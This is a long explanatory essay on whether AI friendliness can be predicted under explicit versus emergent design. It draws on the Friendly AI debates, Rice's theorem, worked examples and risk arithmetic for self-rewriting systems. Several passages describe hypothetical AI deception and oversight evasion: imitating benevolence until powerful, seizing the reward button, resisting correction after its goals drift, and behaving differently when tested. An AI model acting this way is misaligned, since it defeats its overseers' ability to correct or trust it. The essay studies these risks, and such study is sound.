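# Emergence versus explicit design in artificial general intelligence, and whether friendliness can be predicted

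## What are explicit design, emergent design and friendliness?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than just one task such as playing chess or sorting photographs. People might build such a machine by explicit design or by emergent design. In explicit design, the makers specify the parts and understand how they interact, as engineers do with a lift or a bridge. In emergent design, they set up a process, such as simulated evolution or the training of a neural network, that produces workings nobody specified. Since about 2000, researchers have disagreed about which approach can lead to general intelligence, and which would let anyone know in advance that the machine will be friendly to people and stay that way.

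### Friendliness, and how much of a system anyone has to predict

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it for AI systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term described outward behaviour and did not imply a particular mechanism, such as copying human friendship instincts into a machine. Yudkowsky added that programmers should not have to tell such an AI what to do in every possible situation. For example, a Friendly traffic controller has to find out which side of the road produces fewer accidents and send cars there.

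Nine years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defined Friendly AI by its motivations rather than its behaviour, as having "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". Motivations and behaviour don't always match. A well-meaning system might do harm because it believes something false, and the paper warns that an unsafe one might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. A workable definition, drawing on both versions, is that a Friendly AI reliably acts for the benefit of people and continues to do so as it becomes more capable.

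A practical reason for the move towards motivation is that nobody can hope to predict everything a very capable system will do. Chess is the standard example. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that if you knew exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would move, you could play at least as well as it does. Yet the stronger you believe the program to be, the surer you are that it will win. Yampolskiy (2019) claims a formal proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Even if the proof holds, it applies to specific actions and doesn't rule out predicting that the system will win.

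Yudkowsky made the same point with a drive to the airport in the essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A passenger in a strange city cannot predict any of the driver's turns but can still be confident of where the car will end up, because the passenger knows what the driver is trying to do. The equivalent of that destination for a system is called its optimisation target, which is the outcome its choices tend to bring about, even if its makers intended a different one. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that guarantees about a system should cover its optimisation target. For example, inspecting the chess program Deep Blue might establish that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, although it cannot establish that Deep Blue will beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

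A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 raises a mathematical worry about even this more modest aim. It shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even simple multiplication. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, answered that chip-makers still produce chips that multiply, because they confine themselves to designs they can understand. Similarly, civil engineers don't have to determine whether an arbitrary heap of steel would carry a lorry. They need one bridge that they can show holds at least 30 tons, and proving that lower bound is enough. Rice's theorem rules out a universal test, but it doesn't make any particular system impossible to analyse, whether that system was written by hand or trained.

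### A design that someone wrote

A thermostat program is one of the smallest examples of explicit design. It needs only three rules, which switch the heater on if the room is below 19 °C, switch it off if the room is above 21 °C, and otherwise leave it as it is.

Suppose the room always warms while the heater is on and always cools while it is off. The heater comes on when the temperature drops below 19 °C and goes off when it rises above 21 °C, so once the room is within that range it stays there, apart from a small overshoot while the heater responds. Anyone can work this out from the rules without running the program, but not when the heater will switch, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. One reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* used a thermostat to argue that there is nothing mysterious about predicting a result without predicting the steps, since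 this is how control systems work.

However, the argument depends on its assumption. On a very cold night, a weak heater may run constantly while the room drops to 15 °C, even though the program follows its rules perfectly. Explicit design is also a matter of degree. Ten thousand rules written by twenty programmers are still hand-written, but quite possibly no one person understands how they all interact.

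### A design that a score selected

A genetic algorithm searches for designs by copying, varying and selecting them over many generations. Take designs that consist of ten bits, each a 0 or a 1, so that there are 1,024 possible designs. Let the score be the number of ones among the first eight bits. The ninth and tenth bits have no effect on it. The procedure might run like this:

1. The computer generates twenty designs at random. Their scores average about 4, and the best of them usually scores 6 or 7.
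2. It scores all twenty and discards the ten lowest, drawing lots where there are ties. This is selection.
3. It copies each of the ten survivors once, and gives every bit in each copy a one-in-twenty chance of flipping. This is mutation.
4. The ten survivors and their ten copies become the next generation, and the computer returns to step 2.

The design 11011011 01, for example, scores 6 (the gap sets off the last two bits, which aren't scored). A copy whose third bit mutates to 1 scores 7 and outlasts its parent's generation, while a copy whose first bit mutates to 0 scores 5 and soon disappears. Within a few dozen generations, every survivor will normally score 8. The eight scored bits then stay fixed, because any copy that loses a one scores lower than its rivals and disappears.

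Selection does not favour any particular values for the last two bits. The designs 11111111 00, 11111111 01, 11111111 10 and 11111111 11 all score 8. Which of them fills the population depends on the last two bits of the first successful design, and afterwards on random mutations and random draws. Before the run, each of the four is equally likely to be the design an engineer picks at the end. Someone who knows only the score can therefore predict the first eight bits with near certainty but can only guess the last two, and running the algorithm for longer doesn't help. If the ninth bit controlled what the design did in a situation that never arose during scoring, its behaviour there would be a matter of luck. Experiments are needed to find out whether evolved and trained systems go wrong in this way in practice.

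### A design that training calculated

Today's best-known AI systems are neural networks, and engineers train them by a different method, gradient descent. A neural network is in effect a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, the weights. Training starts from a measure of error, the loss *L*. For each weight *w*, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

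*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, and the right answer for an input of 3 is 6. If the loss is the squared error, *L* = (3*w* − 6)², its slope is 6(3*w* − 6). If *w* starts at 1, the output is 3, the loss is 9 and the slope is −18. A step size of 0.01 moves *w* to 1.18, which lowers the loss to about 6.05. The next step moves *w* to about 1.33, and further steps bring it closer to 2. Training a large model repeats the same procedure with billions of weights at once.

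Gradient descent adjusts a single network by calculated steps, whereas evolution selects among random variants in a population, so the common description of training as a kind of evolution is misleading. Even when trainers reward good behaviour instead of supplying right answers, they are still adjusting one network. It produces varied outputs, and gradient descent makes the rewarded ones more likely. Chance affects training through the starting weights and the order of the examples.

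Training can still leave part of a network's behavior undetermined, as with the two spare bits. Suppose the small network has two inputs, with weights *a* and *b*, and in every training example the inputs are equal and the right answer is twice their common value. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 then fits perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays the same throughout training. A network that starts from 0 and 0 finishes at 1 and 1, while one that starts from 1 and 0 finishes at 1.5 and 0.5. The two networks give the same answer on every training example, but when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, one outputs 1 and the other outputs 1.5.

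### What "emergent" means

"Emergent design" describes where a system's workings came from. Philosophers and scientists mostly use "emergence" to describe the relation between a whole and its parts, and the two ideas are easy to confuse.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, distinguished weak emergence from strong emergence. In Timothy O'Connor's account, which Bedau criticised, a strongly emergent property has causal power over a system's parts that does not come from those parts. Bedau found this logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and could see no active research that needed it. A property of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". Weakly emergent properties are not mysterious, because the parts produce them entirely.

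Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway and run on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict indefinitely, such as the glider, five living cells that shift one square diagonally every four steps. The R pentomino also starts with five cells, but it spreads irregularly and sends out gliders. As far as anyone knew, Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. He was making a claim about which derivations exist, not about human ignorance. An ideal calculator would still have to go through the steps, though it would do so faster than we do.

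Conway specified every rule of that game, so a fully explicit design can have emergent properties, and understanding each part does not guarantee that one can predict the whole. Emergent design can also have predictable results. The ten-bit search is an example, since one can tell without running it which eight bits will end up as ones. Bedau's definition is rather strict for real software. He allowed for looser versions, such as a property whose derivation is far too long for any human to grasp. Debates about AI use "emergent property" in a similar sense, to mean a property of a whole system that people cannot in practice derive from its parts without running or observing it.

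Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that there is no agreed definition of emergence. They set a minimum requirement that a shorter, coarser description of the system must still predict what it does. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses bulk quantities to predict how water flows and ignores the individual molecules. Bedau's definition covers cases where predicting a system from its parts is laborious, while this one covers cases where the system is easier to predict as a whole. The two are compatible, and Berenstain combines them in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* by adding to Bedau's condition a requirement that the large-scale states be compressible. A compact description would be useful for predicting friendliness, because if one of a model's goals predicted its behaviour, nobody would need to trace the billions of weights.

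Whether language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, have emergent properties in this sense is less clear than popular usage suggests. Krakauer and colleagues sort the claims into three kinds. The first concerns sudden jumps in ability as models grow. In an often-repeated example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with six billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Some jumps like this become smooth curves when researchers choose a more continuous measure of success. The second kind concerns abilities for which nobody specifically trained the model. The third concerns internal "world models", as when a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello represented the board. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence incomplete in every case, though they find the world models the most suggestive. They also question the word "emergent"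 itself. The complexity of a whirlpool comes from simple, nearly identical water molecules, whereas a language model takes in an enormous body of structured human knowledge, and training tunes every one of its weights individually. They argue that if training in effect programmed a behaviour into the model, that behaviour can hardly be called emergent.

That is a fair complaint about the scientific term, though it doesn't affect the distinction between the two kinds of design. Training may well have produced an ability, but no person wrote down how it works.

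### Where present systems lie

Current systems are mostly, but not entirely, emergent. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts them with video games in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. With a language model, people choose the architecture (the general layout of the network), the broad type of data and the training algorithm, including the training objective. The mechanisms that do the thinking form during training, and Amodei says people understand them poorly. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Similarly, a gardener picks the species, the water and the trellis, but the plant's exact shape is hard to predict, or to explain even afterwards. Developers also add hand-written parts around the model, such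 as input and output filters, so a finished product mixes both kinds of design.

### Three grades of assurance

People who ask "Can we know that it is friendly?" want different amounts of certainty, so the question has no single answer. It helps to separate three grades of certainty.

The highest is proof. The thermostat argument is an informal example, because the rules and the assumption about heating and cooling together imply that the room stays inside the band. A proof covers only the property as stated, under the listed assumptions, so the thermostat argument doesn't cover heaters that are too weak.

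A bound on the probability of failure is the next level of assurance below proof. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and the testers drew the cases at random from the situations in which people will use it. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the system would pass every test only about 5% of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. That still allows close to a thousand failures in a million uses. The bound also depends on the tests representing real use, so it no longer holds if the situations change, or if the system can tell when it is being tested and acts differently.

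The weakest grade is a record of passed tests, with no claim about how well they represent the future. Such a record is still useful, since a failed test is informative. But all four designs that the genetic algorithm kept will pass a test that reads only the first eight bits. Amodei makes the point more sharply about deceit, which is especially hard to detect by testing outward behaviour. He compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

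None of these grades is exclusive to explicit or emergent design. Companies release most hand-written commercial software because it has passed tests, while a few lines of algebra prove where the two-weight network will end up, even though training, not a programmer, sets its weights.

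## Why did early Friendly AI theorists want a mind designed by hand?

Early Friendly AI theorists cared so much about explicit design because they expected the machine to rewrite itself after people had finished building it, perhaps a great many times, and they wanted its optimisation target to stay the same through every rewrite. Proofs are also possible for systems that aren't explicitly designed, so the possibility of proof alone doesn't explain their preference.

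### From self-improvement to a design people understand

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI might quickly go far past human intelligence because it could improve its own code, add hardware and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He concluded that safeguards must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such safeguards would work for a while and then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could control the AI by force.

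Yudkowsky's 2006 draft chapter was stricter. He wrote that programmers should not count on being able to monitor the AI, rewrite it against its will, or control it with a reward button, which a smarter AI could take from them. They should even assume that it has full access to its own source code. If programmers can't rely on outside controls, the main protection is that the AI doesn't want to do harm, and that has to stay true after each change it makes to itself.

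Some people told Yudkowsky that this was hopeless, because any powerful AI could delete its constraints. He answered that being able to change one's goals isn't a motive for doing so. He wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. A system that judges each proposed change by its present goals would reject a similar change to those goals. But it could still change them by mistake. For example, an AI might install a faster planner that, because of a bug, also weighs outcomes a little differently. Every later version would then judge changes by the altered standard.

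Yudkowsky looked to chip-makers for a way to avoid such mistakes. Engineers can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it leaves the factory, so they prove the design correct beforehand. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple checker verifies every line, which makes a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as one of ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might do the whole job itself, inventing large changes to its own code and proving each one correct before making it. He offered this as one way its goals might stay knowably stable, but didn't work it out in detail. Whether a system can prove such things about its successor is a separate problem in logic.

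The popular methods of the time suited this plan badly. In the published chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) called neural networks opaque because their users have no idea how they reach their decisions. Evolutionary programming, which applies genetic algorithms to program code, produces code that mostly does what its makers asked in the circumstances they tested, but that may also "do something else on the side". The two unscored bits in the ten-bit search are a harmless example. If an AI evolved its own successor this way, the successor would have the tested behaviour plus any untested behaviour that came with it, and would then produce the next successor. Yudkowsky judged the method intrinsically unsuited to his plan, which needed cycles of self-improvement that "precisely preserve a stable optimization target".

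He also didn't think anyone could add friendliness at the end. He compared the danger to the Y2K problem, in which programmers had failed to foresee a later requirement and the repairs proved very expensive. He feared that mature, powerful, public techniques would together yield AI but not Friendly AI, so that a safe design would mean redoing three decades of work. Better hardware would make this more likely, because more computing power reduces how much builders need to understand to create an AI, but does not similarly help them make it friendly. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding at all.

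That forecast about hardware has held up well. Companies built the leading systems of 2026 with enormous computing power and little understanding of how they work. Another passage in the chapter likened the early belief that such networks would be "intelligent" to alchemy. The comparison is still partly fair as a complaint about missing explanations, but the success of these systems shows that it implied the wrong thing about which methods would work.

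### What a perfect test score can hide

Yudkowsky often illustrated this worry with a story about tanks. Researchers for the US Army trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of plain forest, and it sorted another 100 photographs without error. In the Army's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank pictures all came from cloudy days and the forest pictures from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report and warned that the story may be apocryphal.

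Yudkowsky used the tank analogy against Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then hard-wire the result as the machines' basic values. Such a machine might behave well while it could get smiles only by doing useful things for people. With far more power, it might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces also satisfied the recogniser, and fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied that the analogy doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in general, and pointed to a newer version of his proposal, in which people's expressions of agreement keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This improves on a recogniser that never changes, but it works only while people can still correct the machine, and Yudkowsky was worried about what would happen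 once they couldn't.

Writing a mind by hand is meant to prevent what Eliezer Yudkowsky called technical failure, where the code doesn't do what its makers think it does. It doesn't prevent philosophical failure, where they build what they intended but it was the wrong thing to build. Programmers who wrote their favourite political system into an AI as a fixed instruction would fail in this second way, because the AI would keep applying the system even after finding that it made people miserable.

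A goal that survives a million rewrites also can't be a list of today's moral opinions. Yudkowsky and colleagues remarked in 2010 that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They considered programming an AI to do what people would have told it to do if those people knew more and could think faster. That goal would stay fixed even as the moral judgments that followed from it changed.

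### Wilson's narrower demand

Supporters of the Friendly AI programme were asking for much less than the ability to predict everything a mind would do, which critics often took the programme to require. A post of 20 September 2005 to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, shows the difference. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own general-intelligence project, had been defending the role of emergence, and Richard Loosemore held that guarantees about such a system were impossible. In that post, *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) replied with twelve numbered points that set out his own position and, to a lesser extent, the Singularity Institute's.

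Michael Wilson wanted the AI's optimisation target to stay within a certain region. He didn't need to know its specific behaviour or the contents of its thoughts, and he was happy to have "all kinds of emergence" inside those limits. He wanted strong assurance that the target would stay there, partly because people who feel sure something will work but have no technical argument for it are usually wrong. He wanted people to try hard to meet this demand before giving up on it. If it turned out to be impossible, he agreed that development should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods available, though perhaps after enhancing human intelligence first.

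This approach severely restricted the parts a designer could use. Everything had to be "Bayesian from the ground up", meaning that the system handles uncertainty by the rules of probability, and "causally clean". Wilson didn't define the second phrase, but *Creating Friendly AI* has a section on "cleanly causal" goal systems, in which a subgoal has value only because the system predicts that it serves a higher goal. For example, a clean system collecting money to buy medicine would stop if the medicine became free, while a system that had learned to value money for its own sake would continue.

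This ruled out most of the powerful techniques Wilson knew, including improved genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own layout. He objected that they don't reliably obey constraints. He likened them to "soft" real-time software, such as a video player that may drop the odd frame, as opposed to "hard" real-time software, such as a brake controller that can't miss its deadline. He had come to believe that all of these techniques had acceptable or even better replacements, but said this was only his personal opinion.

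Wilson's most ambitious claim was that any set of rational components, combined in a rational framework, forms a rational whole, so the guarantee still holds as the system grows. He had no room to say exactly what "rational" meant, and the claim depends on that definition, because consistent parts can form an inconsistent whole. Suppose three components each rank the options A, B and C consistently. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. If they decide by majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the combined system has no consistent ranking. Wilson could fairly answer that majority voting isn't a rational framework. But then the hard problem is finding a rational framework, and he was still working on a demonstration.

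Wilson also separated "Friendliness content", which is what the AI should aim at, from "Friendliness structure", which is how it keeps aiming at it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had written about content, which he called "the thing-we're-trying-to-do". Wilson was sceptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about content but supported the work on structure. The separation is useful because people who disagree about ethics can still share a theory of stable goals. It also shows that work on structure would achieve little alone, since an AI that always keeps a bad goal is worse than one whose bad goal might change.

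Wilson agreed with his opponents that emergence could produce an AI. He called it "entirely possible", given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, and said the institute would worry less if it weren't. The case for explicit design therefore did not depend on its being the only way to get general intelligence. He thought theory suggested that strong verification was probably achievable with unlimited computing power. Whether any design could achieve it on real machines was an open question, and he knew of nobody else working on it. Wilson also thought explicit design was the better way to build an AI even for someone who cared nothing about safety, but he presented this as a weaker claim, and the success of trained networks since then counts against it.

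### How reliable would each rewrite have to be?

Suppose every rewrite has the same chance *p* of spoiling the optimisation target, the rewrites are independent, and nobody can undo a failure. The chance that the target survives *n* rewrites is then

*P* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even if *p*, the chance that a rewrite loses the target, is only 1 in 1,000, the chance that the target remains intact after 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a *p* of about 1 in 100,000. Yudkowsky and colleagues had in mind a million code changes in a row, which would require a far lower *p*.

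| Chance of failure per rewrite | Target survives 1,000 rewrites | Target survives 1,000,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | effectively 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to human survival at the end of the 2006 draft. A person who never aged would still need an almost zero yearly risk of accident to live a million years, and couldn't even cross a street. The figures also make proof more appealing than testing. By the rule behind the 3,000 tests in the previous section, showing with similar confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, and each rewrite produces a new system to test.

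However, the 37% depends heavily on its assumptions, including that rewrites fail independently of one another. Suppose instead that the AI checks its rewrites by a method that has a 90% chance of being sound. If the method is sound, no rewrite ever fails, but if it is flawed, one rewrite in a hundred does. Before anyone knows which is true, the risk for any single rewrite is still 1 in 1,000, yet the chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites is now 90%. Almost all the danger comes from the possibility that the method is flawed, which people could study before the AI starts. This makes the outlook less grim, but it also strengthens the case for understanding the design.

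The risk might also fall as the AI gets better at checking its work. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 per rewrite and halves after every 100 rewrites, the target has about an 82% chance of surviving however long the process continues. Yudkowsky described something similar in *What I Think, If Not Why*. In his default scenario, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly and may let its values drift. Once it becomes clever enough to guarantee its own improvements, its values are frozen, along with any errors introduced earlier.

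Repair changes the odds even more. If something catches and reverses 90% of failures before the next rewrite, the effective risk per rewrite drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites rises from 37% to about 90%. Catching 99% of failures raises it to about 99%. A fairly sloppy process with a good checker therefore does as well as an extremely careful process without one. But an AI whose target has changed can't be its own checker, because it will judge by the new target and resist correction for the same reason it once had to resist changes to the original. Repair needs a checker that the rewrite hasn't touched, such as people or an earlier version of the system, with the power to enforce corrections. Yudkowsky's rule against relying on outside control rules out this safeguard. If people will keep that power for a long time, the compounding argument is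 much weaker.

Failure also needn't be all or nothing, because Wilson's region allows for small errors. If each rewrite moves the target one small step in a random direction, then after 1,000 rewrites it will typically be about 32 steps from where it began, because random steps largely cancel out. A steady bias of only a tenth of a step per rewrite adds 100 steps over the same period, because it always pushes in the same direction. A wide enough region can therefore allow for a good deal of random error, but even a slight constant bias will eventually move the target out of any region.

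### Inspection or diversity

Yudkowsky also had a more everyday reason to prefer methods that people can read. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a bank that uses a learning algorithm to assess mortgage applications. The algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet it approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If it is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, finding out why may be almost impossible. If it is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the applicant, an auditor could follow the branches and might discover that it was using addresses in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted algorithms that take over social decisions to meet the standards we set for officials, including transparency and predictability. Predictable rules let people plan their lives, even when the rules aren't the best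 possible ones.

This is a good argument for readable systems, which aren't quite the same as hand-designed ones. A computer usually learns a decision tree from data, so nobody designs its branches by hand. A tree with a hundred thousand branches is also no easier to read than a network.

Chris Santos-Lang's *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* argues instead for keeping several kinds of decision-maker, an approach that resembles managing biodiversity. Designers model machines on successful teams rather than on one successful individual. They measure how differently the people in a team go about the evaluative part of a decision, add machines that differ in similar ways, and monitor the balance. This could help, because a reviewer who reasons differently may notice what a decision tree misses. If two methods each miss one bad loan in 100 and their errors are independent, both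 will miss the same one only once in 10,000. Methods that learned from the same biased records will share many errors, though, which shrinks the benefit. Diversity is also a better answer to the bank's problem than to self-modification, because a team restrains its members only while none of them can overpower the rest.

### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel (2010), an adviser to the institute and one of its critics, used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably lead to an involuntary end for the human race. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he accepted that advanced AGI carries significant risks but rejected the near-certainty of this outcome, for which he had seen no rigorous argument.

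Goertzel reconstructed the argument himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture will probably improve very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"). The result will probably be a superhuman mind that doesn't fit complex, fragile human values well enough to keep people around, because the great majority of possible minds don't. He thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them. He argued that engineers build particular minds and can teach them, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. He also doubted that human values are so fragile that an approximate copy would be disastrous. He objected to the word "provably" too, because a proof about the real world always rests on assumptions that somebody has to find reasonable.

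Goertzel was right that nobody had demonstrated the strong claim. Yudkowsky's chapter gives little support for it. He lists as a fallacy the argument that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could, with no account of its motives, and he warns against generalising about all possible minds. The point about random selection is only a partial answer, though, because engineers choose a design deliberately but choose its optimisation target deliberately only as far as they understand what they have built. If the tank story had been true, it would have been an example of people carefully choosing a network and getting one that detected the weather instead of tanks.

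Some readers on the forum LessWrong replied that a catastrophe didn't have to be nearly certain to be alarming. One asked why Goertzel was puzzled that others were frightened if he admitted a significant chance that a project like his could destroy everything people value. This seems a better argument for caution than the Scary Idea, but it is a different claim, since a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would justify great care without making a proof the only acceptable safeguard.

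The remaining dispute was largely about the order of work. Goertzel wanted to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study their ethics along with their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Wilson thought researchers should work out how to build a safe system in principle before working out how to build one in practice. Lessons from a robot toddler may not carry over to something cleverer than its teachers. But errors in a theory can go unnoticed when there are no systems to test it on, and Wilson himself complained that almost nobody was working on practical designs. The two sides kept talking, and in January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute, opened a public exchange with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with points they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course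 in general.

### "Grown, not crafted"

AI developers followed Goertzel's approach, at least in working from experiments, using neural networks. Yudkowsky restated his case with these systems in mind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue, in almost the same words as Amodei, that modern AI is grown and not crafted. Engineers can see all of a finished model's weights without knowing how it will think, just as someone can sequence a person's DNA without knowing how that person will think.

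This description is hardly controversial. Yudkowsky's proposed remedy has changed more than his diagnosis. In 2008 he hoped researchers would learn to build a Friendly AI on firmer foundations. In 2025 he and Soares called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

In a critical review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill disputed its inference that a "grown" AI would be lethal. The book compares training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. MacAskill objected that developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce something that keeps to its goal in new surroundings, and that they can choose the training situations and observe the results. He also thought the book treated evidence that training gives imperfect control as evidence that it gives catastrophically little.

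Both objections count against an argument that rests on opacity alone, since people have long bred dogs without knowing how a dog's brain works. But Yudkowsky and Soares also use Yudkowsky's older argument about an AI that outgrows its programmers. They argue that developers can watch and correct a system only while it is too weak to stop them. The behaviour that matters most comes later, when the system is strong enough to stop them and they can't fix a mistake the way a dog breeder can with the next litter.

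## Why did others hold that general intelligence cannot be designed by hand?

Wilson's plan needed a designer who could predict a whole mind's goals from its parts and the rules connecting them. Richard Loosemore, his opponent on the SL4 mailing list, thought nobody could do this for a mind that worked. Others cared less about the theory and pointed out that researchers had been trying to write intelligence by hand for decades without much success. Of these two arguments, only Loosemore's, if it works, also rules out guarantees of friendliness.

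### Loosemore's complex systems

Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, started from systems of many similar, fairly simple parts that do some computing, send each other messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically, and some freeze into a single state soon after starting. A few settle into orderly large-scale patterns, and he reserved the name "Complex", with a capital C, for those. He claimed that nobody can derive such patterns from the rules for the parts analytically, that is, by solving equations rather than running the system and watching. He didn't expect this to change, because solvable problems have always been a tiny part of mathematics, and he agreed with those who think many of the others are impossible to solve, not just hard.

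Like Bedau, Loosemore used the Game of Life as his example. Suppose three living cells sit in a row on an empty grid. The middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The empty cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three living cells, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and one step later it turns back into a row, although rotation isn't in the rules. Enthusiasts have found many regular forms like this, including "guns" that fire gliders forever. Loosemore imagined an equation that would take the rules and produce the complete list of regular forms, and he said nobody will ever find it because it doesn't exist.

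Loosemore thought AI designers were in the same position. They choose the parts based on what they want from the whole, so to build a mind that reasons well about probabilities, they give it parts that follow the rules of probability. He saw no reason to expect the whole to share that property. Such a mind might work quite well with a few tidy pieces of knowledge from its programmers, then gradually stop working as it learned more. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with a flat pattern, which seems to fit as long as one looks at only a small patch.

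Loosemore concluded that absolute guarantees of friendliness are impossible if working AGI systems are Complex. He left room for other kinds of evidence that a system is friendly, and he came to argue that such minds could be stably benevolent. He also believed people could build AGI by other methods. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he added a postscript conceding that a fully Bayesian AGI might not be Complex, though he saw "overwhelming indications" that it would be. His impossibility claim therefore depends on a premise he had not established.

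Goertzel's definition, which Wilson quoted in September 2005, was milder. Under it, a behaviour of a whole system is unpredictably emergent if we know it could be predicted from the parts in principle, but the calculation is extremely difficult in practice. Faster computers and better methods could make that calculation easier, whereas Loosemore's barrier would remain however fast computers became. Both ideas differ from surprise, which is how the philosopher David Chalmers defined weak emergence in *Varieties of Emergence*. For example, the rotating row may surprise someone who has only read the rules, but anyone can check it in a minute.

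### The demand for one prediction

Yudkowsky asked Loosemore for one technical insight from his field that would help someone make better-than-random guesses about specific outcomes. Loosemore refused in his reply of 8 September 2005. He was claiming that a certain kind of prediction fails, and he thought a demand for a predictive equation missed the point.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because Loosemore also claimed a "massive body of evidence" that the behaviour of complex systems doesn't resemble their local mechanisms, so that a Bayesian mind made from Bayesian parts would be a rare exception. He could have supported this claim about frequency by counting how many adaptive systems researchers had studied and in how many the designed property carried over, but he gave no figures. Researchers may also have picked many of these systems because they behave surprisingly, which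 would make them a poor guide to systems that engineers build to behave predictably.

Loosemore also compared the Bayesians to followers of Ptolemy, who could fit any planetary motion by adding epicycles (circles upon circles) without finding the real mechanism. Yudkowsky answered that ellipses beat epicycles because they are simpler. If ellipses took too much computation, astronomers would have to approximate them with circles, and they would do this better if they knew that planets really move in ellipses. Probability theory could likewise be the ideal that a practical mind approximates. This is a good reason for a designer to learn the theory, but Loosemore doubted that a machine full of approximations would stay close to the ideal, and the analogy doesn't show that it would.

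In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky objected to "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as an explanation in its own right, because someone who accepts it can make no new predictions. He didn't mind people saying that one thing emerges from another if they then give a specific model, as physicists can when they say that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms. He added that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark.

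*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that calling consciousness emergent conveys more than calling it a phenomenon. Whether it does depends on the definition. It does under one that Chalmers tried out in some notes, which limits emergence to complex, interesting functions that come from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways. A neural network qualifies, but a big business program in COBOL doesn't, because programmers put the complexity into the way its simple circuits work together. Calling an ability emergent can therefore give some information about where it came from. It still doesn't explain how the system works, and Yudkowsky's complaint is fair against anyone who offers only the label. Loosemore went somewhat further, since he predicted that certain designs would seize up.

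### What a missing formula leaves open

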